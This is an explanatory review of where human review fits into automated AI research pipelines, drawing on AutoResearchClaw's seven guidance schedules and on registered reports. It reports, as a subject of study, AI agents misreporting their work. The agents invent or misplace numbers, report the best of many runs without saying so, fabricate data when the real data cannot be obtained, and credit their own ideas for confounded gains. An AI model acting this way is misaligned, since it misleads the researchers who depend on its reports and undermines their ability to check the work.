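# When to guide automated research: human review before experiments, after them, or both

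## Where a person can step into an automated research pipeline

Automated research is the use of AI systems to carry out a scientific study, from choosing a question to writing the paper. Most of it so far is in machine learning and other fields where experiments are computer programs, because software can then do every step without a laboratory. The systems run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write prose, plans and code. A language model becomes an agent when other software lets it act. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the output, and the model uses the output to choose what to do next. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines an autonomous research agent as a system that handles at least one stage of a study and chooses its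 own next action within that stage, which excludes a chatbot that a scientist prompts at every step.

An automated research pipeline is a fixed sequence of stages, from question to paper, that AI agents carry out. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran one for 417 hours without human intervention, and it produced 166 complete machine-learning papers at about $1,120 each. No scientist can follow 166 studies from start to finish, so it matters at which stage she checks the work.

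### From question to paper

A small invented study shows the steps. It tests whether removing duplicate emails from a spam filter's training data makes the filter more accurate. Agents search and summarise the earlier literature, then state the hypothesis that removing duplicates raises accuracy by at least one percentage point. The design then specifies which ways of removing duplicates to compare, which collections of email to use, how many repetitions to run and which statistical test to apply. An agent writes the program, the program runs, and other agents analyse the measurements, draft the paper and check its numbers and references.

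Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, divide this work into 23 stages, which group as follows.

| Step | What it produces | Stages in AutoResearchClaw | Human input at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | A goal and sub-questions | 1–2 | Pre-experiment |
| Literature | Shortlisted papers, gaps in knowledge | 3–7 | Pre-experiment |
| Hypothesis | Two to four testable predictions | 8 | Pre-experiment |
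| Design | Datasets, methods to compare, computing budget | 9 | Pre-experiment |
| Code | The program and a time estimate | 10–11 | Pre-experiment |
| Experiment | Measurements | 12–13 | Mid-run, once some results are in |
| Analysis | A verdict on each hypothesis, a decision on what to do next | 14–15 | Post-experiment |
| Draft | The paper, simulated reviews, a revision | 16–19 | Post-experiment |
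| Final check | A quality report, verified references | 20–23 | Post-experiment |

The pipeline produces its first results at stage 12, and everything before that is a plan or a program that has not yet run. Pre-experiment guidance is human input on the literature, hypothesis or design before results exist. Post-experiment guidance is human input on the analysis, draft or final decision after results exist. Mid-run instruction comes when some experiments have finished and others have not started.

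A result here is a measurement that bears on the hypothesis. Data alone do not count, so a study of old tax records has no results until the analysis runs, even though the tax office collected the records long before. Pilot runs are a borderline case, because a person who reacts to one has already seen a little of the outcome. AutoResearchClaw's instructions for writing code, for example, require a trial with three to five repetitions of two conditions to confirm that the measurement varies at all.

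Some pipelines have gates, where work stops until a person approves, changes or rejects it. AutoResearchClaw has three gates, two before any results (after the literature shortlist and after the design) and one at the final quality check. Other pipelines often give people less opportunity to intervene. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 21 disclose some human contribution. According to the survey's full table, 12 of those 21 take only starting material, such as a topic or a code template, while the other nine have a person approve individual steps. A single coder assigned these labels and nobody rechecked them, so the split is approximate.

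### When early and late are the same

Early and late guidance are clearly distinct only if a study runs its experiments once. After the analysis, AutoResearchClaw can go on to the paper, adjust the experiment and run it again, or abandon the approach and return to the hypothesis with the failure on record. Suppose a scientist reads the first analysis of the spam study and points out that one filter trained for longer than the other. If the system then runs a second round with equal training times, her remark is post-experiment guidance for the first round and pre-experiment guidance for the second.

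Other systems are built to work in rounds. The AI Scientist, which Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, goes through four: a first working version, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove or vary one part of a method to see what it contributes. The best program from each round is the starting point for the next. Someone who comments after the second round is both judging finished work and steering the third round, so the timing of guidance has to be described relative to a particular experiment.

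### Failures of design

A design fails when the experiment cannot run, or when it can run but cannot answer the question.

The most basic problem is missing data. The spam study may depend on a collection of emails that the system cannot download. Liu and colleagues report that their closed computing environment sometimes could not load FashionMNIST, a standard set of clothing images. A design can also be too large for the system's time limit. Testing five ways of removing duplicates on four email collections with three types of filter, and repeating each combination 17 times, requires 1,020 training runs. At a minute each, they take 17 hours, and a system with a one-hour limit finishes about 60 of them.

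A confounded comparison runs, but more than one thing differs between the conditions. If the agent removes duplicates from the whole collection, including the emails it sets aside for testing, the two filters are tested on different emails, and a difference in accuracy may have nothing to do with training. Ding and colleagues describe an agent that changes the method, the dataset and a tuning parameter at once and credits its own idea with the gain.

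Too few repetitions leave the answer buried in chance. Training a filter involves random choices, which a number called the seed controls, so accuracy shifts from run to run. If it varies with a standard deviation σ, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of σ√(2/n). With σ at one percentage point and three runs per filter, that is 0.82 points, nearly as large as the one-point gain the study is looking for. An 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% threshold takes about 17 runs per filter. (More repetitions also make the budget problem worse, which is why a designer has to settle both together.)

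Finally, the statistical test may not suit the data. When two filters classify the same emails, their results are paired, and a test for two unrelated groups ignores the pairing. McNemar's test, which uses only the emails on which the filters disagree, would fit.

### Failures of claim

Here the experiment has run, but the paper misreports it. The plainest example is an invented number, such as an accuracy of 97.2% that no run produced. Invented numbers seem to be less common than real numbers taken from the wrong place. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 agent-written papers. About four in five of the numbers that lacked proper support did exist in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. The 18 papers belong to a set of 135, of which only 21 passed an integrity check by a language model.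 That pass rate is uncertain, because a second model judged 30 of the papers and passed twice as many of them as the first. The method section can also be false. *ScientistOne* (2026) includes an audit of 75 papers, one of which describes an algorithm that its code does not contain.

A false claim of statistical significance is a smaller error with similar effects. The draft calls the new filter "significantly better", meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, when the test found no significant difference or nobody ran one. The draft can also claim more than the data support, for example by presenting a result from one collection of English emails as a finding about text classification in general. *Position* (2026) argues that AI scientists will defend general claims that their own data contradict. Its evidence comes from a physics simulation, so it is unclear how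 common this is in other fields.

Omitted runs are harder to see, because every number in the paper may be correct. An agent might train the filter forty times and report only the best attempt. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents reported the best of many near-identical training runs and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all. Most of the claimed improvement disappeared once the evaluator removed the selection that the task did not allow.

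### How the two families mix

Both kinds of failure appear in finished papers. Tang and colleagues recruited volunteer researchers who wrote 282 reviews of 140 FARS papers, with access to the code, logs and raw outputs. Reviewers noted flaws in experimental design in 22.7% of the reviews, overinterpretation in 17.7%, contradictory numbers or statements within a paper in 13.1% and fabricated results in 7.4%. These percentages don't reliably show how common each kind of failure is relative to the other. The design category includes hand-picked seeds and suppressed runs, which belong with failures in the claims, and a language model assigned the categories. Reviewers also never saw studies too badly designed to yield a paper.

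One family can also turn into the other when an agent that cannot obtain its data makes some up and reports the result as real. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) tests for this with 33 scenarios in which admitting failure is the only correct response. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that 34.2% of the 231 runs ended in failure or a flawed output. Because the scenarios are designed as traps, the figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

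Some failures are neither design failures nor claim failures. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* also summarises a 2025 audit by Beel and colleagues of the first AI Scientist, in which five of twelve experiments failed to execute and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or hallucinated numbers. The wrong numbers are claim failures, but a well-designed experiment can still crash because of a programming error. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) report that three of their four attempts at automated papers failed during implementation or evaluation. One recurring cause was that the agent, under pressure to get something running, drifted from the planned method. A reviewer who approves the plan beforehand can't catch this drift, and one who reads only the finished paper may also miss it.

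### The hypothesis, and why the two reviews may be unequal

The hypothesis here is that human review before experiments fixes flaws in their design and review afterward fixes flaws in the claims, so a pipeline with both should do better than one with only one of them. It comes from Liu and colleagues, who ran AutoResearchClaw under seven schedules of human guidance and got their best papers from one that included guidance both before and after the experiment.

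We can expect an asymmetry because a late reviewer can always narrow a claim but cannot supply missing evidence. If the spam study used one email collection, she can cut "text classification" down to that collection. If it trained each filter three times, she can strike out "significantly", but she cannot supply the other 14 runs. Liu and colleagues write that late guidance "cannot generate experimental evidence from nothing". She can send the study back for another experiment, but then she is giving early guidance on the next round, and the first round has already used up its budget. Ding and colleagues point out that an unsound hypothesis can consume an entire run before anyone notices.

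The division is less strict than the slogan suggests, though. Choosing a statistical test is part of the design, but if the system saved each filter's verdict on every email, anyone can replace an unsuitable test afterwards with little work. Omitted runs can also be restored to the paper from the logs. An early reviewer has no sentences to correct, but she can set the main comparison in advance and insist that the paper report every run, which leaves less room for a misleading claim. Whether a repair needs new measurements probably matters most. Missing data and missing repetitions require them, and a confound usually does, but a wrong test often does not.

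### Designs that go unchecked

Ding and colleagues find that automated pipelines rarely check their own experimental designs, which makes early human review more useful. The systems verify that a hypothesis is specific and measurable, that the program finishes and that it reports a number. They seldom verify that only one thing differed between the conditions or that the study had enough repetitions, and they seldom record how many comparisons the agent tried before it found the one in the paper. Leaving out the number of comparisons can by itself make a chance result look like a discovery. If an agent makes 20 independent comparisons and there is no real effect in any of them, the chance that at least one passes the 5% significance threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

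In FARS, an experiment plan can pass inspection without anyone testing its logic. Automated validation checks the plan's file format, required fields, category names and task order. A separate agent then compares each step's execution plan with the original proposal, but a plan that matches the proposal will also reproduce any confound in it. FARS and AutoResearchClaw both have agents that criticize ideas before the experiments, and AutoResearchClaw's "contrarian" agent looks specifically for confounds. Ding and colleagues consider such debate of limited value, because agents that run on the same model tend to share its blind spots.

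Their verdict on design is an interpretation of the literature, not a count. The seven features they coded for each system do not include soundness of design. The closest figures concern disclosure. Of the 24 systems, 16 disclose how they selected their results, and nine release the seeds or execution records needed to repeat the work. Even the figure for selection is shaky, since two coders agreed on only 60% of a ten-system sample.

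Inspecting the work afterward is a poor substitute for stepping in earlier. Ding and colleagues' survey cites a 2026 study of how to find the decision that caused an agent's outcome. Re-running the agent's steps with one controlled change identified that decision far more reliably than having a model judge the record, which did about as well as chance. But a re-run is a new experiment, which a reviewer of a finished paper does not have. The survey also recommends calculating how many repetitions a study needs and publicly committing to its main comparison, both of which have to be done before the experiments run.

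## Registered reports: reviewing studies before and after the results

The idea that advice is more useful before an experiment than after it is much older than automated research. In 1938 the statistician Ronald Fisher said that consulting a statistician after an experiment often amounts to asking for a post-mortem: "He can perhaps say what the experiment died of" (quoted in Cook, 2010, *From R. A. Fisher, 1938*). Fisher was giving a presidential address to the First Indian Statistical Congress, according to *Ronald Fisher*, a collection of his sayings. The spam study with three training runs per filter is a good example of his point.

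Fisher's remark concerns only the design, but a sound experiment can still end in a misleading paper. Since 2013 some journals have offered registered reports, in which reviewers examine a study before the data exist and again when the paper is finished. This format is the closest human precedent for guiding automated research at both points.

### From preregistration to registered reports

Registered reports grew out of preregistration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) defines preregistration as a public commitment to hypotheses, methods and analysis plans before data collection. Researchers usually post a dated plan in an online repository, so readers can tell predictions from explanations thought of afterwards and see whether the researchers switched to an analysis that made their results look better. Preregistration alone doesn't require anyone to review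 the plan.

*The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) traces the idea to the logician Charles Peirce, who wrote in 1878 that a hypothesis should come before the observations that test it. In medicine, a 1997 US law required clinical trials to be registered, and a public registry opened in 2000. Review before the results took longer to spread. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed in 1966 that journals judge studies on their procedures alone, and a parapsychology journal did something similar from 1976 to 1992, but other fields didn't notice. The neuroscience journal *Cortex* was among the first to offer the modern format, in 2013. By the time of Chambers and Tzavella's review, 295 journals offered it and had published 483 completed papers between them.

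### The two stages

Suppose the researchers behind the spam study submit it as a registered report. They send the journal their question, hypothesis, method and analysis plan, plus any pilot data, but no results. Chambers and Tzavella advise authors to use a pilot or simulated data to check beforehand that the plan is feasible.

The Stage 1 reviewers then ask whether the hypothesis can answer the question, and whether the plan ties each hypothesis to a sample size, a test and an agreed interpretation of every possible outcome. Many journals require 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size. The spam study would then need about 22 training runs per filter instead of about 17. Reviewers also check that the authors don't intend to treat a non-significant result as proof that duplicates make no difference, because showing that takes a different kind of test. They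 look for quality checks that don't depend on the main result, such as checking that a filter trained on shuffled labels does no better than guessing.

Once the reviewers are satisfied, usually after revisions, the journal grants acceptance in principle. It promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan and draw conclusions that fit the evidence. The authors collect data only after this acceptance. The *Journal of Consumer Research*'s *Registered Report Guidelines* (2026) describe the Stage 1 paper as a "contract" for how the authors will conduct, analyse and interpret the study. *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists, explains that later changes to the plan must be minor and need the editor's approval.

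At Stage 2 the authors submit the approved plan together with the results and a discussion. Reviewers check whether the authors followed the plan, whether the quality checks succeeded and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Authors may add analyses they thought of later if they label them as such. Reviewers may not reopen the hypothesis or the method, because knowing the results could bias their judgement. If they spot a design flaw that Stage 1 missed, the authors usually add a paragraph about it to the discussion, and editors can't demand another experiment. Outright rejection at this stage is rare, and it had never happened at the three journals where Chambers edited registered reports.

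Liu and colleagues propose nearly the same division of labour for AutoResearchClaw, except that their pipeline can still run new experiments after the analysis.

### Why the test has to be fixed early

Replacing an unsuitable statistical test after the results are in requires no new data, but it is risky because whoever picks the replacement can see which test gives the better result.

Suppose removing duplicates has no effect on accuracy, and an agent runs k independent tests at the 5% threshold. Each test has a 0.95 chance of correctly finding no effect, so the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which gives the 64% figure for 20 comparisons. Tests on the same data are rarely independent, so the table also shows two cases in which they overlap.

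| Number of tests (k) | Independent tests | Every pair correlated at 0.5 | Tests that always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | about 18% | 5% |
| 20 | 64.2% | about 42% | 5% |

Testing both accuracy and error rate adds no risk of a false positive, because each determines the other. Testing accuracy on long emails as well as on all emails adds some risk, because the two measurements only partly overlap. Such correlation makes a false positive less likely than it would be with independent tests, but 20 correlated tests still produce one about eight times as often as a single test. The middle column assumes two-sided tests whose statistics follow a normal distribution.

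A reviewer who knows that the agent ran 20 tests can correct for them by dividing the threshold by 20, which brings the overall risk back to 5% or less. She can't do that if the paper mentions only the test that worked. The agent can cause the same problem by looking at the data first and then running only the one test that seems promising. The other 19 still matter, because it would have chosen one of them if the data had come out differently. Vaccaro calls this the "garden of forking paths", a name taken from the statisticians Gelman and Loken.

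### What comparisons of published papers show

If early review and the promise of publication reduce this kind of bias, registered reports should contain more failed predictions than standard papers. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard papers. The data supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports.

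The two groups differ in more than how they were reviewed, though. Chambers and Tzavella point out that authors who know the journal will publish a null result may bring it riskier hypotheses, and that careful researchers may be more drawn to the format. The two groups also differ in topic. Only about half of the hypotheses in published registered reports come from original studies rather than replications, and replications often fail. In a large 2015 replication project that Vaccaro cites, 97% of the original studies had significant results but only 36% of the replications did.

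A rough calculation suggests that riskier hypotheses can't account for the whole gap. If a share π of the tested hypotheses is true, and every test has 90% power and a 5% threshold, the expected share of positive results is 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π). The 44% rate in registered reports then implies that about 46% of the hypotheses are true, which is plausible. No value of π gives the 96% rate in standard papers, because even if every hypothesis were true, only 90% of the tests would come out positive. The calculation treats a positive result as a single significant test, and the rate would be higher if authors counted partial support as support. Even so, the rate in standard papers is hard to explain without some selection of results.

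More null results don't necessarily mean better experiments, so Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021), in *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports*, asked 353 researchers to directly rate the quality of 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers from psychology and neuroscience. As the Center for Open Science (2021) explains in *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor*, half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the rest covered similar topics in the same journals at about the same time. Each reviewer read one paper of each kind in random order, and rated the question and method before seeing the results.

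Registered reports scored higher on all 19 criteria, by an average of 0.46 points on a difference scale from −4 to +4. The advantage was 0.99 for the rigour of the method (95% credible interval 0.62 to 1.35) and 0.97 for the rigour of the analysis. It was only 0.13 for novelty (interval −0.24 to 0.49), so this study does not clearly show that early review makes research more or less original.

Matching on lead author reduces self-selection, but the same author may still save her most carefully planned projects for registered reports. The blinding was also only partial, and several of the researchers worked at the Center for Open Science, which promotes the format. Errington himself says the causal conclusion is less certain than one from a randomised trial would be.

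These comparisons also can't show how early review would do by itself. Standard papers go through peer review too, after the results are in, so the studies compare early and late review with late review alone. Registered reports change two things at once, since reviewers see the design sooner and the journal promises to publish. The promise may explain much of the rise in null results, and an automated pipeline has no obvious equivalent. Better methods are more likely to come from the early review, because a reviewer can still ask for another control or a larger sample. At some journals, reviewers judge the method of a finished study without seeing its results. They can't improve the design, so this variant could help to separate the two effects.

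Later studies mostly had similar results. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports in psychology, health and related fields with two standard papers, and again found fewer supported hypotheses in the registered reports. In a smaller sample of 12 papers of each kind, she found some signs that authors had rewritten their hypotheses to fit the results, all of them in the standard papers. Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, found a smaller gap in sport and exercise science. The first hypothesis was supported in 70% of registered reports and 86% of standard papers, a difference that chance could explain (p = .095). Across all hypotheses, the rates were 54% and 79%, a clearer difference, but all the registered hypotheses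 came from only ten papers. Neither study randomly assigned papers to a format, so self-selection remains a problem.

### Whether authors keep to the plan

A plan restrains authors only if someone compares it with the paper. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) made this comparison for 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science*, which had not reviewed the plans. Two studies followed their plans completely, and in a third the authors disclosed every change. The other 24 each contained at least one change that the authors did not fully disclose. These changes affected the statistical analysis in 13 studies and the rules for excluding data in 12.

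Some departures are harmless or even sensible, as when a planned model does not fit the data. But in about half of these studies, some part of the analysis had changed without full disclosure, even though a reader who sees a preregistration badge will assume that the authors chose the test in advance.

In *A registered report of preregistration practices in studies of electroencephalogram (EEG)*, Clayson, Carbine and colleagues found 385 preregistrations and registered reports for studies that record the brain's electrical activity. Of these, 92 had led to published papers. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, only 15 of the 92 followed their plans in full. That figure doesn't show how much the second review helps, because it includes both reviewed and unreviewed plans. Clayson suspects that the departures from the plans come more from haste than bad faith, and suggests that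 journals find reviewers committed to checking the plan. In an automated pipeline, a gate can act as an enforced preregistration, as in HLER, a pipeline for economics research.

### Preregistering experiments with AI agents

Vaccaro proposes extending preregistration to experiments in which AI agents are the participants, such as having language models play an economic game to see how they bargain. A pipeline that runs machine-learning experiments uses AI as the scientist instead, but it involves many of the same choices and can work through them faster than a person can.

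Vaccaro lists more than thirty such choices. A researcher can reword the prompt until the expected behaviour appears, switch models or model versions, or change the temperature, which controls how random the output is. She can retry failed responses, decide what counts as a refusal, and choose among statistical tests after seeing their results. Another run may take seconds and cost pennies, so little discourages her from trying again.

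To show how much such choices can matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models display anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number pull an estimate towards it. The experiment had 2,430 versions, combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above one. A researcher could pick versions that support almost any conclusion. Vaccaro offers the spread only as an illustration. Some of it presumably reflects real differences between models and questions, so it does not measure how often published findings are false.

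Under the proposed template, researchers register the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the main outcome, the statistical test and the rules for excluding responses. They must also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried. If a study proceeds in steps, they can register decision rules instead of a fixed design. For example, they might plan to use a longer context in the next round if the agents answer fewer than 20% of the pilot questions correctly.

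The economist John Horton and colleagues argue that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, since anyone who doubts the result can run it again. Vaccaro replies that the same low cost makes it easy to try many versions without disclosing them. Publishing the code doesn't solve this, because it lets others repeat the final version but doesn't show them the earlier ones. A harder objection is that a researcher can explore first and then register the version that worked. The template's questions about pilot work make that riskier, but Vaccaro concedes that a dishonest researcher can still lie.

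The template, like the automated validation in FARS, doesn't require anyone to judge the design, so an agent could register a confounded comparison and run it exactly as registered. Catching that flaw requires a Stage 1 reviewer, and Vaccaro recommends that conferences and journals look to registered reports as one model.

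## AutoResearchClaw: one pipeline under seven schedules of guidance

An experiment that Liu and colleagues published in May 2026 tests early and late review separately, which the studies of registered reports do not. They ran AutoResearchClaw's 23-stage pipeline on ten machine-learning topics under seven schedules of guidance, which they call modes. One mode has no guidance, one has it only before the experiments, one has it only after the results, and the other four have it both before and after. The pipeline attempted each topic once in each mode, for a total of 70 runs.

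### The seven modes

The topics are small, such as which way of rescaling data most helps a classifier that labels each item by its nearest neighbours, or which way of handling data works best when one category is rare. *ARC Bench*, the public release of the benchmark that contains these topics, estimates 3 to 13 minutes of computing per study. It isn't entirely clear which ten topics the experiment used. Liu and colleagues say in one place that the ten include reinforcement learning and finance, but none of the first ten topics on their list is about either.

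The guidance consisted of scripted interventions, which are comments written in advance and inserted at set stages. No live reviewer took part. Modes that cover the same stage use the same comment there. The main stages are the literature shortlist (stage 5), the hypotheses (8), the design (9), the analysis of results (14), the draft (17) and the final quality check (20).

| Mode | Stages guided | Valid runs | Mean quality | Accept rate | Accepted, out of ten topics |
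|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | None | 8 | 4.03 | 25.0% | 2 |
| Pre-Experiment | 5, 8, 9 | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | 14, 17, 20 | 6 | 5.08 | 50.0% | 3 |
| Gate-Only | 5, 9, 20 | 10 | 5.03 | 50.0% | 5 |
| CoPilot | 5, 8, 9, 14, 17, 20, plus pauses when the system is uncertain | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Thorough | The boundaries of eight phases | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50.0% | 5 |

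A valid run ends in a usable paper and doesn't stop for lack of results. Mean quality is the average score of only the valid papers, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the accept rate is the share of those papers that score at least 5. For example, Post-Experiment's accept rate of 50% means that three of its six papers were accepted, but its other four topics produced no paper, so the last column counts acceptances over all ten topics.

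CoPilot's extra pauses come from SmartPause, a feature that estimates how uncertain the system is at each stage and stops for a person when the estimate passes a threshold. The threshold changes with experience, so the system pauses more often at stages where the person often overrules it and continues without pausing at stages the person nearly always approves. AutoResearchClaw's *Human-in-the-Loop Co-Pilot Guide*, which documents a released version of the software, lists a low automatic quality score and the importance of the stage as further triggers. It says the system needs at least five runs to adapt to a reviewer. None of the seven modes isolates SmartPause, and because a script takes the reviewer's place, SmartPause has no person's habits to learn.

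The released co-pilot mode also differs slightly from the one in the table. It pauses after the code, the outline and the simulated reviews, among other places, but the guide lists no pause for the analysis at stage 14. The guide gives the human time as 30 to 60 minutes per run, which the experiment could not measure because it had no live reviewers.

### The published explanation

Liu and colleagues take these results to mean that early and late guidance "address different failure modes". They say early guidance fixes problems with feasibility, which is whether the system can carry out the design. On topic T02, for instance, it shrank an oversized design. Late guidance fixes problems with claim faithfulness, which is whether the paper's statements match the measurements in content and scope.

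On this account, early guidance alone rarely raises a paper's score because a workable design doesn't stop the draft from claiming too much. Late guidance alone leads to some of the strongest individual papers but can't help a study that has nothing to report. CoPilot does best "because it spans both halves".

They also argue that the placement of guidance matters more than its amount. Step-by-Step covers every stage but scores about two points below CoPilot. They attribute this to approvals at unimportant stages, which "add noise without information". This is odd if Step-by-Step really received the same six comments as CoPilot, since an approval asks for no change. Perhaps the approvals did disrupt later stages. It's also possible that Step-by-Step's comments were less substantive than the general description implies, or that CoPilot scored higher by chance.

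### Do the two gains add up, or more?

Four of the schedules form a two-by-two design. Full-Auto has no guidance before or after experiments, Pre-Experiment has it only before, Post-Experiment has it only after, and CoPilot has it at both points. Full-Auto had 2 acceptances, and Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment had 3 each. If the two kinds of guidance worked independently, their gains would add up and we would expect CoPilot to have 4 acceptances, but it had 7.

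| Measure | Neither | Early only | Late only | Both, if the gains add up | Both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, out of ten topics | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Valid runs | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Mean quality of valid papers | 4.03 | 4.28 | 5.08 | 5.33 | 7.27 |
| Mean quality, invalid runs scored 1 | 3.42 | 3.62 | 3.45 | 3.65 | 6.02 |

The bottom row gives every invalid run the lowest possible score, so that a mode can't improve its average by failing on the difficult topics. This matters most for late guidance, whose gain over Full-Auto is 1.05 points among the finished papers but almost nothing over all ten topics. CoPilot still leads under this scoring, and its lead exceeds the sum of the separate gains by about 2.4 points.

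These numbers suggest that each kind of review makes the other more useful, which is a stronger claim than saying that both help. This is plausible because a paper may need repairs from both reviews to pass the threshold.

But the excess of three acceptances comes from four small counts. An exact test of whether the two kinds of guidance reinforce each other, measured by the odds of acceptance, gives p = 0.53. A rough 95% interval for the excess runs from −2.5 to 8.5 topics, so the data are compatible with anything from interference between the two kinds of guidance to a very large benefit from combining them.

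### Six comments against three

CoPilot provides guidance both before and after the experiment, but it also provides twice as much, with six scripted comments compared with three each in Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment. A clean test of timing would also need a mode with six comments before the experiment and another with six after it.

The true difference may be larger, because the paper's intervention counts are inconsistent. Its results table lists 6 interventions for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, but its text lists 19 and 29. Step-by-Step's 29 could be 23 approvals plus six substantive comments, and CoPilot's additional 13 could be SmartPause interruptions, but Liu and colleagues explain neither discrepancy. If those 13 interruptions carried advice, CoPilot had more than six times as much guidance as either one-sided mode.

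Gate-Only has three comments, like Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment, but two come before the experiment and one after the draft. It got five acceptances, against three for each of the other two, and all ten of its runs were valid. With invalid runs scored 1, its mean quality was 5.03 and Post-Experiment's was 3.45. Post-Experiment's mean rises to 5.08 if it includes only the six topics where it had a paper. So with the same number of comments, splitting them between the two stages did better than putting them all before or all after the experiment. The direction agrees with the hypothesis, though a difference of two acceptances is small, and the comments at different stages may not have been equally useful.

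Thorough and Step-by-Step also have guidance on both sides, but the published explanation barely covers what their results imply for timing. Together with Gate-Only and CoPilot, they had 20 acceptances in 40 runs (50%), compared with 6 in 20 (30%) for the two one-sided modes and 2 in 10 (20%) for Full-Auto. The advantage of two-sided over one-sided guidance is smaller than CoPilot alone suggests, and an exact test gives p = 0.17. CoPilot had the best result of the four two-sided modes, and the best of several noisy results tends to be an overestimate.

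The scripts give every mode the same advice at a given stage, so differences in reviewer skill can't favour one schedule. But a script written in advance can't respond to the experiment's results. This probably hurts late guidance more, since a late reviewer is mainly useful for comparing the draft with what the experiment found. Early guidance may also have benefited from hindsight. On topic T10, CoPilot's guidance included an instruction to check for the same failure that ruined the unguided run, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the script's writer already knew what tended to go wrong. A scientist reviewing a new design wouldn't have that knowledge.

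### Did early guidance make studies feasible?

If early guidance fixes feasibility, it should increase the number of valid runs, but Pre-Experiment and Full-Auto both had eight in the direct comparison. Liu and colleagues accurately describe Pre-Experiment as "widely valid", but the description also fits Full-Auto, which has no guidance. CoPilot also had eight valid runs, so its advantage over Full-Auto lies entirely in the scores of the papers it finished.

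The way the runs failed explains part of this. Of the 13 invalid runs, 11 stopped at stage 17, where the pipeline checks that the experiments have produced a usable measurement before it drafts a paper. The cause always lay in an earlier stage. In some runs the code produced no proper table of results, the environment lacked a software package, or a dataset wouldn't load. In others the design was too large for the time available or contained an invalid setting. Liu and colleagues don't say how many runs failed for each reason.

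A reviewer can spot a design that is too large but is much less likely to foresee a missing package. Even the unavailable dataset isn't clearly a design error. FashionMNIST sometimes failed to load, but it is on the list of datasets the environment is supposed to have preinstalled, so a well-informed reviewer would have approved it.

The other modes give the published explanation more support. In Gate-Only, Pre-Experiment, CoPilot and Step-by-Step, which all have guidance on both the literature and the design, 36 of 40 runs were valid (90%). In Full-Auto and Post-Experiment, which have no early guidance, 14 of 20 were valid (70%; p = 0.07 for the difference). Thorough also has early guidance, but at different stages, and seven of its ten runs were valid. Including it lowers the 90% to 86%. Early guidance may well prevent some failed runs, even though the direct comparison shows no effect.

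Two other comparisons suggest how easily chance can produce a gap of this size:

- Post-Experiment and Full-Auto are the same until stage 14, by which time most of the doomed runs already had no usable measurements. Yet Post-Experiment had six valid runs and Full-Auto had eight. A strict comment at stage 14 could conceivably send a study back for another experiment that then fails, but ordinary variation between runs is the simpler explanation.
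- Gate-Only and Pre-Experiment receive the same comments at stages 5 and 9. Pre-Experiment has an extra one on the hypotheses, and Gate-Only's third comment, at stage 20, comes too late to rescue a run that stopped at stage 17. Gate-Only had ten valid runs and Pre-Experiment eight. Unless advice about hypotheses makes studies fail, this looks like chance too.

*PaperClaw* (2026) tested another pipeline on a much smaller scale and concluded that human guidance mainly improves the weakest runs. In AutoResearchClaw, CoPilot rescued no more runs than Full-Auto, but it did improve the finished papers. In *PaperClaw*, a person gives feedback on an automatically written draft, and the system reruns only the stages that the feedback affects. One guided paper and one unguided paper both scored 7.0, while another unguided draft that never got beyond a feasibility check scored 3.0. This evidence is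 very limited because the guided and unguided papers were on different topics. The stalled draft was also a separate study, so the scores don't show what guidance would have done for it.

### How much could be chance

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two modes were equally good. The counts below are acceptances out of ten topics.

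| Comparison | Accepted | p (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| CoPilot and Full-Auto | 7 and 2 | 0.07 |
| CoPilot and Pre-Experiment, or Post-Experiment | 7 and 3 | 0.18 |
| CoPilot and Gate-Only, or Step-by-Step | 7 and 5 | 0.65 |
| Gate-Only and Full-Auto | 5 and 2 | 0.35 |
| Gate-Only and Pre-Experiment, or Post-Experiment | 5 and 3 | 0.65 |
| Pre-Experiment, or Post-Experiment, and Full-Auto | 3 and 2 | 1.00 |

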